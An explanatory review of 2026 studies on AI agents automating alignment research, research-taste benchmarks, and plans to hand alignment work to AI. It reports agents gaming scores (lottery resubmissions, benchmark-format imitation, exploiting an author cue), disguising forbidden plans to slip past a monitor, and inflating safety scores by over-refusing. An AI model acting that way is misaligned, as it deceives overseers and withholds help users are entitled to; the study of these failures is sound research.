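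One of the tricks involved a better explanatory hypothesis than anything in Overlap Density. Wen and colleagues had collected code from many different language models so that the writing style would not give away the answers. An agent worked out how to group the solutions by the model that had probably written them, and found that some groups were correct more often than others. It had inferred a hidden cause, the author, and used it to predict which solutions would be right. The case suggests that agents can form explanations when these help to raise a score, including explanations the researchers did not want them to find, although the concept of an author was already familiar and the agent could quickly confirm from the score that the idea worked.

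Harder test questions did not expose such shortcuts because they contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues conclude that researchers should test agents' methods on entirely new datasets, and that agents should work on several kinds of task from the start. PGR also does not directly measure whether a model deceives or flatters its users, the kind of failure that agents tackled in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026).

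## Claude agents on ten alignment failures

Researchers have built benchmarks for flattery, deception and several other common failures of language models, so a computer can score attempts to fix them. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported that Claude agents had reduced ten such failures in small models. They later made the report more accurate by changing its title from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* to *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, and by adding "largely" to their claim that the agents' methods preserved the models' other abilities.

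### How the agents worked

For each failure, the researchers chose an openly available model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. Four agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods and of what is known about the failure's causes. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating these steps:

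1. Read the survey and the other agents' results, search the web, and choose a method.
2. Write a short paper that says why the failure arises and why the method should reduce it. The agent can't change the paper after seeing a result.
3. Submit the code to a monitor, another Claude model, which checks it against the rules.
4. Train the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, then send it to a separate program for scoring.
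5. Post the score and the code for the other agents.

The rules banned benchmark data, as well as training examples written by Claude or by any model larger than the one being trained. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by having the small model imitate Claude. About three quarters of the methods trained the small model on its own answers.

The second step matters most here because it required the agents to write down an explanation before every experiment, so they couldn't invent one afterward to fit the result. But the scoring program tested only the method, which could work for reasons the agents hadn't thought of.

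### The score and the hidden tests

For each benchmark, the program calculated what share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the method had closed, a measure much like PGR. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is the cube root of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 33%. If the third benchmark doesn't improve at all, the overall score is zero.

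A method can't easily get a high overall score by improving on only one benchmark. The best sycophancy method, for example, closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was only about 26%.

Each failure also had a held-out benchmark, which had to test the same kind of failure in new material. The agents never saw it and did not know its name. For deception, the agents worked on three parts of MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The held-out benchmark was DeceptionBench, which gives models other incentives to deceive. For power seeking and privacy, the researchers held back part of a benchmark the agents were already using, so the held-out test was easier to pass.

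The last test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario that might bring out the failure and talks to the model under test for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. In a jailbreak audit, for example, the auditor might disguise a harmful request as part of a role-play, and the judge scores how much real help the model gives. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge. The researchers had used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri was the only test not used for selection.

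To test whether several benchmarks were necessary, Chen and colleagues also gave one team a single prompt-injection benchmark. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% and −12% on two others it had not worked on. The same method closed 69% of the gap on the study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so a method can do well on one hidden test and still fail on closely related ones.

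### Gains on all ten failures

The agents made progress on every failure:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise says is false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
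| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
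| Sycophancy | Drops a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the original model on the held-out benchmark. The gains remained when the researchers applied the chosen methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri tests, the trained models scored as safer for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods transferred much better than those Wen and colleagues reported in April.

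The audits also show that a method can do well on benchmarks but improve the model's behavior much less in open conversation. On prompt injection, the chosen method lowered the Petri score from 8.7 to 2.1. On deception, the chosen method closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks but lowered the Petri score only from 7.5 to 5.7. A deception method from the middle of the ranking did just as well, at 5.4. The agents' later progress on the deception benchmarks may therefore have added little to the model's honesty in open conversation. The researchers compared only four methods for each of two failures, so it is unclear whether the benefit levels off.

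### What the capability check let through

The researchers rejected methods that damaged other abilities, since a model could avoid harm by refusing everything but would then be useless. They tested general knowledge with 300 questions, school mathematics with 200, and the ability to follow precise instructions, such as using a required format, with another 200.

With so few questions, each result has a wide margin of error, and a method failed only if the trained model's whole 95% interval lay below the original model's. The check could therefore catch only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. The best reward-hacking method, which had the highest safety score of all, lost 10 points in mathematics and passed. Instruction-following got worse for all ten chosen methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Any one of these drops could be noise, but it is hard to attribute all ten to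 chance. The researchers acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

### Comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years and had each published on at least one of the ten failures. The participants had up to eight hours to write a proposal, under the same rules, for a failure of their choice. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. Chen and colleagues then carried out each idea three times and scored it the same way as the agents' methods.

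The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and a team took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. Benchmarks determined the result, so the agents could not win by writing more persuasive proposals, as they might in a study that relies on reviewers.

The comparison is still very uneven. The people submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the agents could correct their mistakes over dozens of attempts. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so luck probably inflates it. The researchers mention both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

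The scoring rule was especially hard on people who had only one attempt. On reward hacking and social bias, all nine human ideas scored zero, which can happen if one benchmark doesn't improve or the idea fails the capability check. On social bias, the agents needed nearly seven hours to find a valid method that scored above zero. But on reward hacking they found one almost immediately, so repeated attempts don't explain their whole advantage.

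Anthropic's summary makes the difference on deception look larger than it was. It compares the agents' best results, which closed 85% of the gap when averaged over several runs, with the average human idea, which closed 20%. The best human idea closed up to 68%, and the agents closed 82% in the main run. A fairer study would let people see their scores and try again for as long as the agents did. That would be expensive, since the researchers paid people $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the hardware for training.

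Human ideas didn't help the agents as starting points either. Thirty runs that began from a human proposal did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. On jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of five agents a different human idea. This made the early methods more varied, but the advantage was gone after about 20 methods, and the agents settled into mostly one family. But in the April study, the team with different starting points seemed to do better. The results may differ because all the August agents could read a survey of published methods, so even the "unguided" ones started with plenty of human ideas.

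### A remedy for deception, and the explanation behind it

The winning deception method is an example of the kind of explanation the agents wrote. The small model says that Canberra is the capital of Australia when simply asked, but it may give another answer if the user offers a $200 tip for a pleasing answer or asks it to continue a document that names Sydney as the capital. The agent concluded that the model has the fact, but that the pressure or the false text changes what it reports.

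The agent predicted that the simple remedy of training the model to give its original answer whatever else the prompt contains would go too far, because the model might learn to ignore all added text, including legitimate instructions. It therefore made pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model had to continue the true passage normally and correct the false one. The agent argued that, since nothing else differed, the model would have to learn to respond to whether the statement was true. It also added examples in which the model had to obey harmless formatting instructions.

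This is an explanatory hypothesis, and one could easily test it by leaving out the true passages and checking whether the model starts to contradict true statements as well. The high score doesn't confirm the hypothesis, because several other parts of the method could have produced that score. The agent also expected its precautions to prevent any loss of other abilities, but this was one of the five methods that lowered instruction-following scores by about 10 points or more.

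The best human idea for deception, like the agent's, was to train the model to give its own honest answers under pressure, with true statements included so that it wouldn't contradict everything. The researcher backed the shared diagnosis with a published experiment on the same model, in which copying activations from a neutral prompt into a pressured one raised the model's resistance to pressure from 49% to 86%. The diagnosis was therefore already in the literature, and the agent's main addition was the matched pairs.

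Chen and colleagues did try to find out why some methods worked better than others, in an experiment on sycophancy. They limited some teams to certain techniques:

| What the agents could use | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with public datasets only | 6.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus training to match a frozen copy's word probabilities | 18.7% |
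| Any technique | 26.4% |

The frozen copy is the original model, which might, for instance, see the question without the user's opinion. Adding this one technique helped far more than freedom in building the data, so the training method seems to matter more than the examples. The result is tentative because it comes from one run of each kind on one model. The experiment is a small piece of explanatory research, but the researchers designed it, not the agents.

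### How new the methods were

Most agents followed the main published approach to their problem. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an idea that builds on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation partway through because it scored better, but it was also a standard technique.

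Their improvements came mostly from how they combined and refined such techniques. The winning sycophancy method, for example, used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activations while it writes. The agent steered the activations away from sycophancy, then trained the model to behave like the steered version.

To compare novelty, the researchers had three Claude models with web search rate how surprising each idea would be to someone who knew the literature. On their scale of 1 to 100, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a sensible adaptation that isn't immediately obvious. The human ideas averaged 42, typical agent ideas 33, and the agents' winning methods 36. The differences are small, and the ratings are uncertain because language models often fail to find the source of a reworded idea. But the ratings give no sign that the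 agents won by being more original.

The researchers then repeated the search on two failures with a filter that approved only methods with a surprise score above 60:

| | Sycophancy: no filter | Sycophancy: filter | Power seeking: no filter | Power seeking: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise score of winning method | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Share of gap closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |

The human ideas for these failures had surprise scores of 36 and 41. Part of the increase is automatic, because the filter let through only ideas that scored high on the same scale. Agents could also resubmit rejected ideas without limit, so they may have learned what the judge scored highly. Still, the result suggests that the agents can propose more than their usual methods.

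In the Petri results, the more novel method was far safer than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was barely better than no training despite its higher benchmark score. A new idea can therefore score higher on a benchmark but work less well in conversation. One filtered run per failure is too few to tell which outcome is more typical.

The agents also seemed to depend on what people had written. In sycophancy runs without internet access, a team with the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap and a team without it closed 20.7%. But a team with both the survey and internet access closed only 23.3%, and internet access is unlikely to have done harm. The researchers found that repeated runs under the same conditions varied by more than these differences, so the survey plausibly helped, but this is unproven.

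### Training a stronger model

Fixing one failure can make another worse, so the researchers also had agents work on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Here the agents optimised the Petri score directly. Average ratings fell from 6.20 to 4.92 in the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 in the larger one, and all ten behaviours improved in both models.

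The easiest way to raise the safety score further was to make the model refuse more requests. For the smaller model, the best version that passed the researchers' checks had an overall safety score of 21.6, while a version that scored 48.0 failed because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 had this problem. The researchers had foreseen it and added a check beforehand, without which the agents' best result would have been a less helpful model.

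They then had one model help align a more capable successor, which is closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 datasets, and the best closed 65% of the gap in the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. That dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data.

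This is an impressive result for so little data. But the agent was now trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test. The comparison with the released model also covers only ten failures, whereas Anthropic's full training must address many others, such as political bias. Anthropic's claim that the dataset is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure is misleading for the same reason. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would survive extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

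The successor also wasn't much stronger. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could align a successor it couldn't understand.

### Cheating and readable results

After the runs, Claude models read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and found attempts to cheat in 39 (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping to score higher by chance, which one agent called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, an agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. These groups overlap. Only one attempt, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three for the alignment failure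 it targeted, and none became a reported result.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors recognised. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitors caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal plans to cheat in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

The short papers were also meant to help people follow the work, since nobody could rerun 1,601 methods by hand. Without such papers, the output of automated research can be very hard to read. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe three of their own projects, each of which produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon. People who looked through these records often formed wrong impressions. The agents also sometimes raised a score without achieving the purpose of the task.

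### Failures that have no benchmark

The agents automated the search for remedies to ten alignment failures. Before the search began, researchers had chosen the failures, defined each as a specific behaviour, and found several benchmarks for it. They also read roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses from every candidate benchmark to check that it measured the intended behaviour and not, for instance, a model's confusion about the question. They chose this kind of problem partly because benchmarks help avoid the unnoticed errors that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

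Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the remaining problems, because without a benchmark the agents have no score to improve. They suggest training a model on examples from earlier generations of AI systems to predict which failures the next generation will have. They also suggest building a tool that turns a few transcripts of a new failure into a realistic test, though someone would still have to notice the failure first. For example, researchers could measure emergent misalignment only after they had noticed it and written questions to test its extent.

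## Judging proposals and choosing experiments

When an alignment failure has no benchmark, an agent can't use a score to decide which of its explanations to pursue. Suppose it has eight equally plausible explanations of why a model misbehaves. Testing them one at a time could take seven experiments. But if four explanations predict one result of an experiment and four predict another, a clear outcome rules out half of them. Three experiments that each split the remaining explanations in half would be enough. Repeating the prompts that first revealed the problem would rule out none, because all eight explanations predict more bad answers.

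The more hypotheses an agent produces, the more it depends on choosing well which ones to test, unless experiments take as few resources as they did for the Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong training.

Research taste covers choosing problems, hypotheses and experiments. Models' performance varied widely across the tests of taste published in the second half of 2026, partly because the tests involve different choices.

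### Which safety proposal is better?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all 135 proposals, in answer to 45 questions. The team wrote some of the questions, and the model produced the rest by working out what might have led to 93 real proposals from Anthropic's fellowship programme. One question was what research would help when defences against prompt injection do well on benchmarks but fail against new attacks.

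Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and stated their confidence. Four of them scored each proposal, then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues compare each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

| How often the other pair agreed | Before discussion | After discussion |
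|---|---|---|
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |
| Judgements made with strong confidence | 59% | 68% |

Before the discussions, experienced researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion did not raise agreement overall. It seems to have helped only when combined with the confidence filter, and the 68% comes from just 65 comparisons.

Recordings of the discussions suggest why agreement was so low. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. A conversation can fix both problems. Another 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, and an experiment might settle these. A further 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, which an experiment wouldn't resolve.

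The final benchmark has 92 pairs, drawn from 50 proposals. In each pair, a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. The team estimates that other researchers agree with these rankings 77% of the time. They had to estimate this because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they drew one score for each at random and compared them. Agreement was 83% on pairs where another researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 of these.

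Claude Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, agreeing with the researchers 60% of the time. No other model did clearly better than guessing. Each model's figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may be only slightly better than chance, and the order of the other models means little.

Part of Fable 5's poor accuracy seems to come from a bias towards proposals that answer the question more directly. When both proposals answered the same question, models tended to favour the more direct one, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

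The comparison also favours the researchers, who could talk to a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model judged alone. Opus 4.6 had filtered its own drafts, which probably removed many of the proposals that a similar model could easily reject. A fairer test would include unfiltered proposals and proposals written by people.

More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree rather than how often they are right. When Si and colleagues had researchers carry out such proposals, the reviewers' earlier scores predicted the results poorly.

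### Better designs, weaker questions

A proposal can combine a dull question with an excellent method, and TASTE's overall score doesn't separate the two. Hall and Myers (2026) evaluated question and method separately in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* They gave 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder, one of Hall's former advisers, and asked them to propose new studies of cause and effect in American politics. PhD candidates and AI models then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which were which. The judges decided which design would answer its question more convincingly, and which study would teach them more about something important.

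The graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Early models often proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in many other ways too. From January 2026, almost all the new models beat Snyder's papers on design. They had begun to look for natural experiments, in which chance or an arbitrary rule makes two groups comparable. (A classic example compares candidates who barely won an election with candidates who barely lost.)

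The graders still found the models' questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's. Hall and Myers wonder whether "quality" is a meaningful target, because the human graders did not agree consistently on which questions were better. But random disagreement would have moved the models' results towards 50%, so it can't by itself explain why the models lost. Either the human graders shared some preference for Snyder's questions, or the AI graders account for most of the difference.

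The result for design also has a weakness. Snyder had to find real data and make the analysis work, but a proposal can describe a natural experiment that turns out to be unusable. The models have learned to propose designs that experts find convincing, which is a real advance on GPT-4, but this doesn't show that they can complete better studies.

### Recognising a hypothesis

Rajwal, Das and Ghosal (2026), in *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?*, tested more directly how well models choose between hypotheses. For each of 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines, a model received the background, the research question and 16 hypotheses, one of which was the paper's own. GPT-5 ranked the paper's own hypothesis first 16.6% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

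Rajwal and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't ask models for a judgement. They gave seven smaller models the background and the question, then measured the probability each model assigned to the words of each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the most probable wording counted as the model's choice. This method picked the real hypothesis about 33% of the time. The best result, 53.1%, came from a model with only one billion parameters, but the researchers selected it afterwards from 14 combinations of model and scoring method, so luck probably helped.

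It would be surprising if such a small model understood 12 sciences better than GPT-5. The model is unlikely to have memorized the papers, because its training data ended in December 2023, before they appeared. A more likely explanation for its result, which Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge, is that the real hypotheses were written by experts and may be more fluent than the alternatives. A method that favors expected wording might also reject the most original hypotheses, since few people would have written anything like them.

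One of their results understates GPT-5's performance. In pairwise comparisons, the real hypothesis beat an alternative only 37.4% of the time, which they describe as below random ordering. But GPT-5 had named only its top five hypotheses, and the calculation counts a real hypothesis outside the top five as losing to all 15 alternatives. Random choices would score 27% under that rule, so GPT-5 did slightly better than chance. Newer models or a different prompt might do better.

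Sometimes no practical experiment can decide between hypotheses, for example about how a future AI system would treat copies of itself, and researchers have to rely on argument. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, combine three tests of this ability:

- Rating arguments makes up 60% of the index. Models judge the strength of arguments against written positions on topics such as philosophy and AI risk, and the score measures how closely they match expert ratings.
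- Consistency makes up 20%. A model should not, for instance, give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone.
- Decision theory makes up the other 20%, with multiple-choice questions about situations in which others can predict a model's behaviour or the model deals with near copies of itself.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest score in August 2026, with 73.6 out of 100, and scores have risen roughly steadily since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91 because the human ratings contain some noise. Yet Opus 5 was close to chance on TASTE, so spotting a weak argument is evidently not enough to predict which project a researcher would choose. Cooper also rated nearly all the arguments, which gives models a single set of standards to match, whereas TASTE's labels come from people who often disagreed.

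### Choosing experiments on a fixed budget

Experiments have the advantage that one can run them and see what happens. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set eight AI research tasks, such as fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. They keep the tasks secret, but published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the researcher chooses 500 million tokens from about 5 billion of raw web text in nine languages. A small model trains on the selection, and the score depends on how well the model predicts clean text in all nine.

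To separate the choice of experiments from programming skill, the model under test only describes experiments and interprets the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The 24 human experts had the same coding agent and computing limit, and started after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. They couldn't use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was used for comparison.

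The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the expert reaches a final score after 40 hours and the model reaches the same score after 20, the multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the calculation uses the model's final score instead. If the expert passed that score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it typically matched the best expert with less than half the computing time. The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. Even the lower end is above the human level, although the comparison favored the experts by setting the model's average over six attempts against the best human attempt. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The model refused one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone hardly changed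 the result.

The records of the attempts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). Without such repeats, a researcher can mistake a lucky run for evidence that a hypothesis is true. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same training, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation.

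More thinking may help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep working while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping early. Its multiplier rose by a factor of 1.38, though this could be chance. Such predictions are useful because an experiment with a predictable outcome is usually not worth running. In a separate test on 1,173 past experiments, the best models closed about half the gap between guessing the previous score and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows.

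### Faster progress or better results?

The compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long the models took to reach them, and found that performance relative to the experts has doubled every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration.

A model can be much more efficient than an expert but finish with only a slightly better score. Suppose each doubling of computing time adds 0.1 to a score, and an expert finishes at 1.0 after 40 hours. A model that is always 0.1 ahead is twice as efficient, because it reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, but its final score of 1.1 is only 10% higher. Another gain of 0.1 would double its efficiency again.

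The example doesn't explain why only efficiency seems to have accelerated. The final scores may also have begun to rise faster, since the statistical test for a change was inconclusive. Both trends also have wide margins of error, from 1.7 to 5.0 months for efficiency and from 8.4 to 29.8 months for final scores.

A laboratory that wants to finish familiar kinds of research sooner should give the most weight to efficiency. Final performance matters more for a problem that experts have failed to solve, because matching their best result in half the time would still leave it unsolved.

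### Is this taste or optimisation?

One objection to TasteVal is that it measures skill at optimising a metric rather than research taste. Every task comes with a number to improve, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, so an agent can do well by learning which changes raise the number without learning why.

Jaffe and Sherburn concede much of this. They claim to measure only the experimental part of taste, not the choice of problems, and attribute progress so far to "shallow and moderate optimization". They also ran an experiment that bears on the objection, hiding the scoring method and the validation data on four tasks so that the models had to decide for themselves how to measure progress. The multiplier of Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the metric,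 and might also have done worse without it.

The visible score probably explains only part of the models' success. In almost every attempt without the metric, the models built their own tests, and Opus 5 often chose public datasets that it expected to resemble the hidden data. These choices required research judgement, even if the aim was still a high score.

The objection has more force for new ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Fable 5 search the literature for the sources of 540 final submissions by models. None contained a new structural component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. Most submissions from the more successful attempts recombined published parts. But the human experts invented nothing on these tasks either. 72% of their submissions also recombined published parts, and only 8% altered a published component. People evidently didn't need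 inventions to do well on TasteVal, so it can't show whether models are worse than people at inventing.

### Problem, hypothesis and experiment

The best evidence for the models' taste concerns experiments on a problem that somebody else has chosen. Opus 5.5's success on TasteVal doesn't show whether it would have picked a worthwhile problem. The models may be worse at choosing problems, since their designs were better than their questions on SnyderBench, Hall and Myers's test. A low score on TASTE is harder to interpret, because a model might agree with researchers about methods but disagree about which risks matter most.

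Zhong and colleagues seem to have found the reverse in IdeaTaste, where models' proposals matched the problems researchers worked on more often than the approaches they used. But an approach that matches no later paper may still be sound.

Models' ability to choose between explanations has had the least direct testing. Rajwal and colleagues asked models to recognise hypotheses that experts had already published, and Cooper and colleagues asked them to judge arguments. Neither group asked a model to choose between explanations that were still unsettled and then ran the experiment that would decide between them.

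Models do best on tests scored by experiment and worst on tests scored by people's opinions. The models may lack judgement about problems, or the tests may be too noisy to detect it, because people often disagree about the quality of questions and proposals. One could carry out both proposals in the TASTE pairs where Fable 5 and the researchers disagreed, and see whose choices worked out better. This would not fully settle whose judgement is better, because a project can succeed and still answer an unimportant question.

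Skill at one kind of experiment may also transfer poorly to another. *Research is exploration* describes taste as a sense, gained from experience, of which experiments will be informative. In its account, taste becomes less useful as a field moves into new territory. An agent that has practised raising scores may have little sense of which experiments would be informative about an alignment failure unlike any in its training.

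TasteVal's method could help test this. Experimenters could give agents and human experts a language model with a hidden objective, let both propose experiments to the same coding agent, and compare how much computing time each group needs to identify the objective. An agent would then do well by choosing experiments that rule out wrong explanations rather than by raising a benchmark score.

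## Plans to delegate alignment research, and the case that errors would go unseen

An agent that chooses uninformative experiments wastes computing time. Its mistakes would be far more serious if developers relied on it to judge whether the next AI system is safe, and several plans for advanced AI would eventually have agents make that judgment.

### How the plan developed

In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, suggested that people might not have to solve the whole alignment problem themselves. They could build a "minimal viable product", an AI system just aligned and capable enough to speed up research on aligning more capable successors. Leike thought the field had more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so the AI would first help by adding labour. But he did not assume that people would have any fundamentally new ideas about alignment, so if such ideas turned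 out to be necessary, AI might have to supply them.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) made this a company goal. A team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then use vast amounts of computing power to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and a fifth of the computing power it had secured. The team also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests would catch them. The AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the later part of the plan as using the automated researcher "to solve the rest of the problem". OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 and Leike moved to Anthropic, but both companies still want to automate alignment research.

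The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the fullest case for this route in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He argues that building a trustworthy, human-level automated researcher should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. It may be easier, so delegating the research could work where aligning one directly fails. Carlsmith distinguishes building such a researcher from "hand-off", the point after which people play no meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. An automated researcher could match the best human experts and still work under supervision.

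Joshua Clymer, a safety researcher, asked in 2025 when developers could safely stop supervising AI agents. Clymer's answer was that the agents must be more capable than the people they replace at everything the task involves, and more trustworthy for as long as the task lasts. One proposed test of capability is to remove the AI safety research of 2024 from a model's training data and see whether the model can rediscover it. Much like tests of models trained only on old texts, this one has known answers, and it would measure hypothesis formation fairly directly. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be harder to establish. Once developers hand over the work, the agents could build a more capable successor, which would build the next one, and so on.

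### What the laboratories plan now

OpenAI lists building an automated AI researcher as one of its three main goals. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September the company had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028 and expects it to be able to work on alignment too.

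People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. When the company sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to safely reach full self-improvement, in which AI systems do all the work of building better ones.

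Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* calls it plausible that the company's systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI teams, as soon as early 2027. Anthropic has also written that it might want Claude to align its stronger successors directly, once Claude is better at alignment research than the best people.

Leike describes the current approach in more detail in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). During 2025, Claude took over almost all of the research coding and most of the reading of transcripts of other models' behaviour. Leike expects the automated researcher to arrive through many small improvements like these, so that developers can improve their safeguards gradually too. The aim is a model that is as good at alignment research as Leike's team and that the team trusts more than itself.

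### The hypotheses each stage requires

As people delegate more, agents need to explain different things, and their mistakes become harder to undo:

| Division of work | What the agents must explain | Likely cost of a bad explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People choose the questions, and agents run the experiments | Why a training run failed or gave an odd result | A wasted run |
| People choose the measures, and agents search for methods | Why a model does badly on a benchmark, and what would change that | A method that fails elsewhere |
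| Agents choose problems and measures, and people review the results | What causes a behaviour, and how it would show itself in a more capable model | A line of research that measures the wrong thing |
| Agents assess and align their successors without effective human checks | What could account for the evidence of safety if the successor were not safe | The release of a misaligned system |

In Anthropic's two agent studies of 2026, people chose the measures and agents searched for methods. The studies are good evidence that agents can do this searching, but they tested almost none of the explaining that agents would have to do if alignment research were handed over to them.

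Cotton-Barratt's *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026) divides the field by kind of work instead of by stage of automation. Empirical research is designing and running experiments once someone has decided what to aim for. Conceptual research is working out what to aim for, how to achieve it and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by checking its training data or supervising it during training.

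Weak hypothesis formation should do the least damage in empirical research, because experiments can expose a bad explanation. For example, one simple explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. OpenAI found evidence against this when it fine-tuned a model that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and that model became misaligned too. But experiments can't test an explanation that nobody has thought of, and running more of them faster won't necessarily help.

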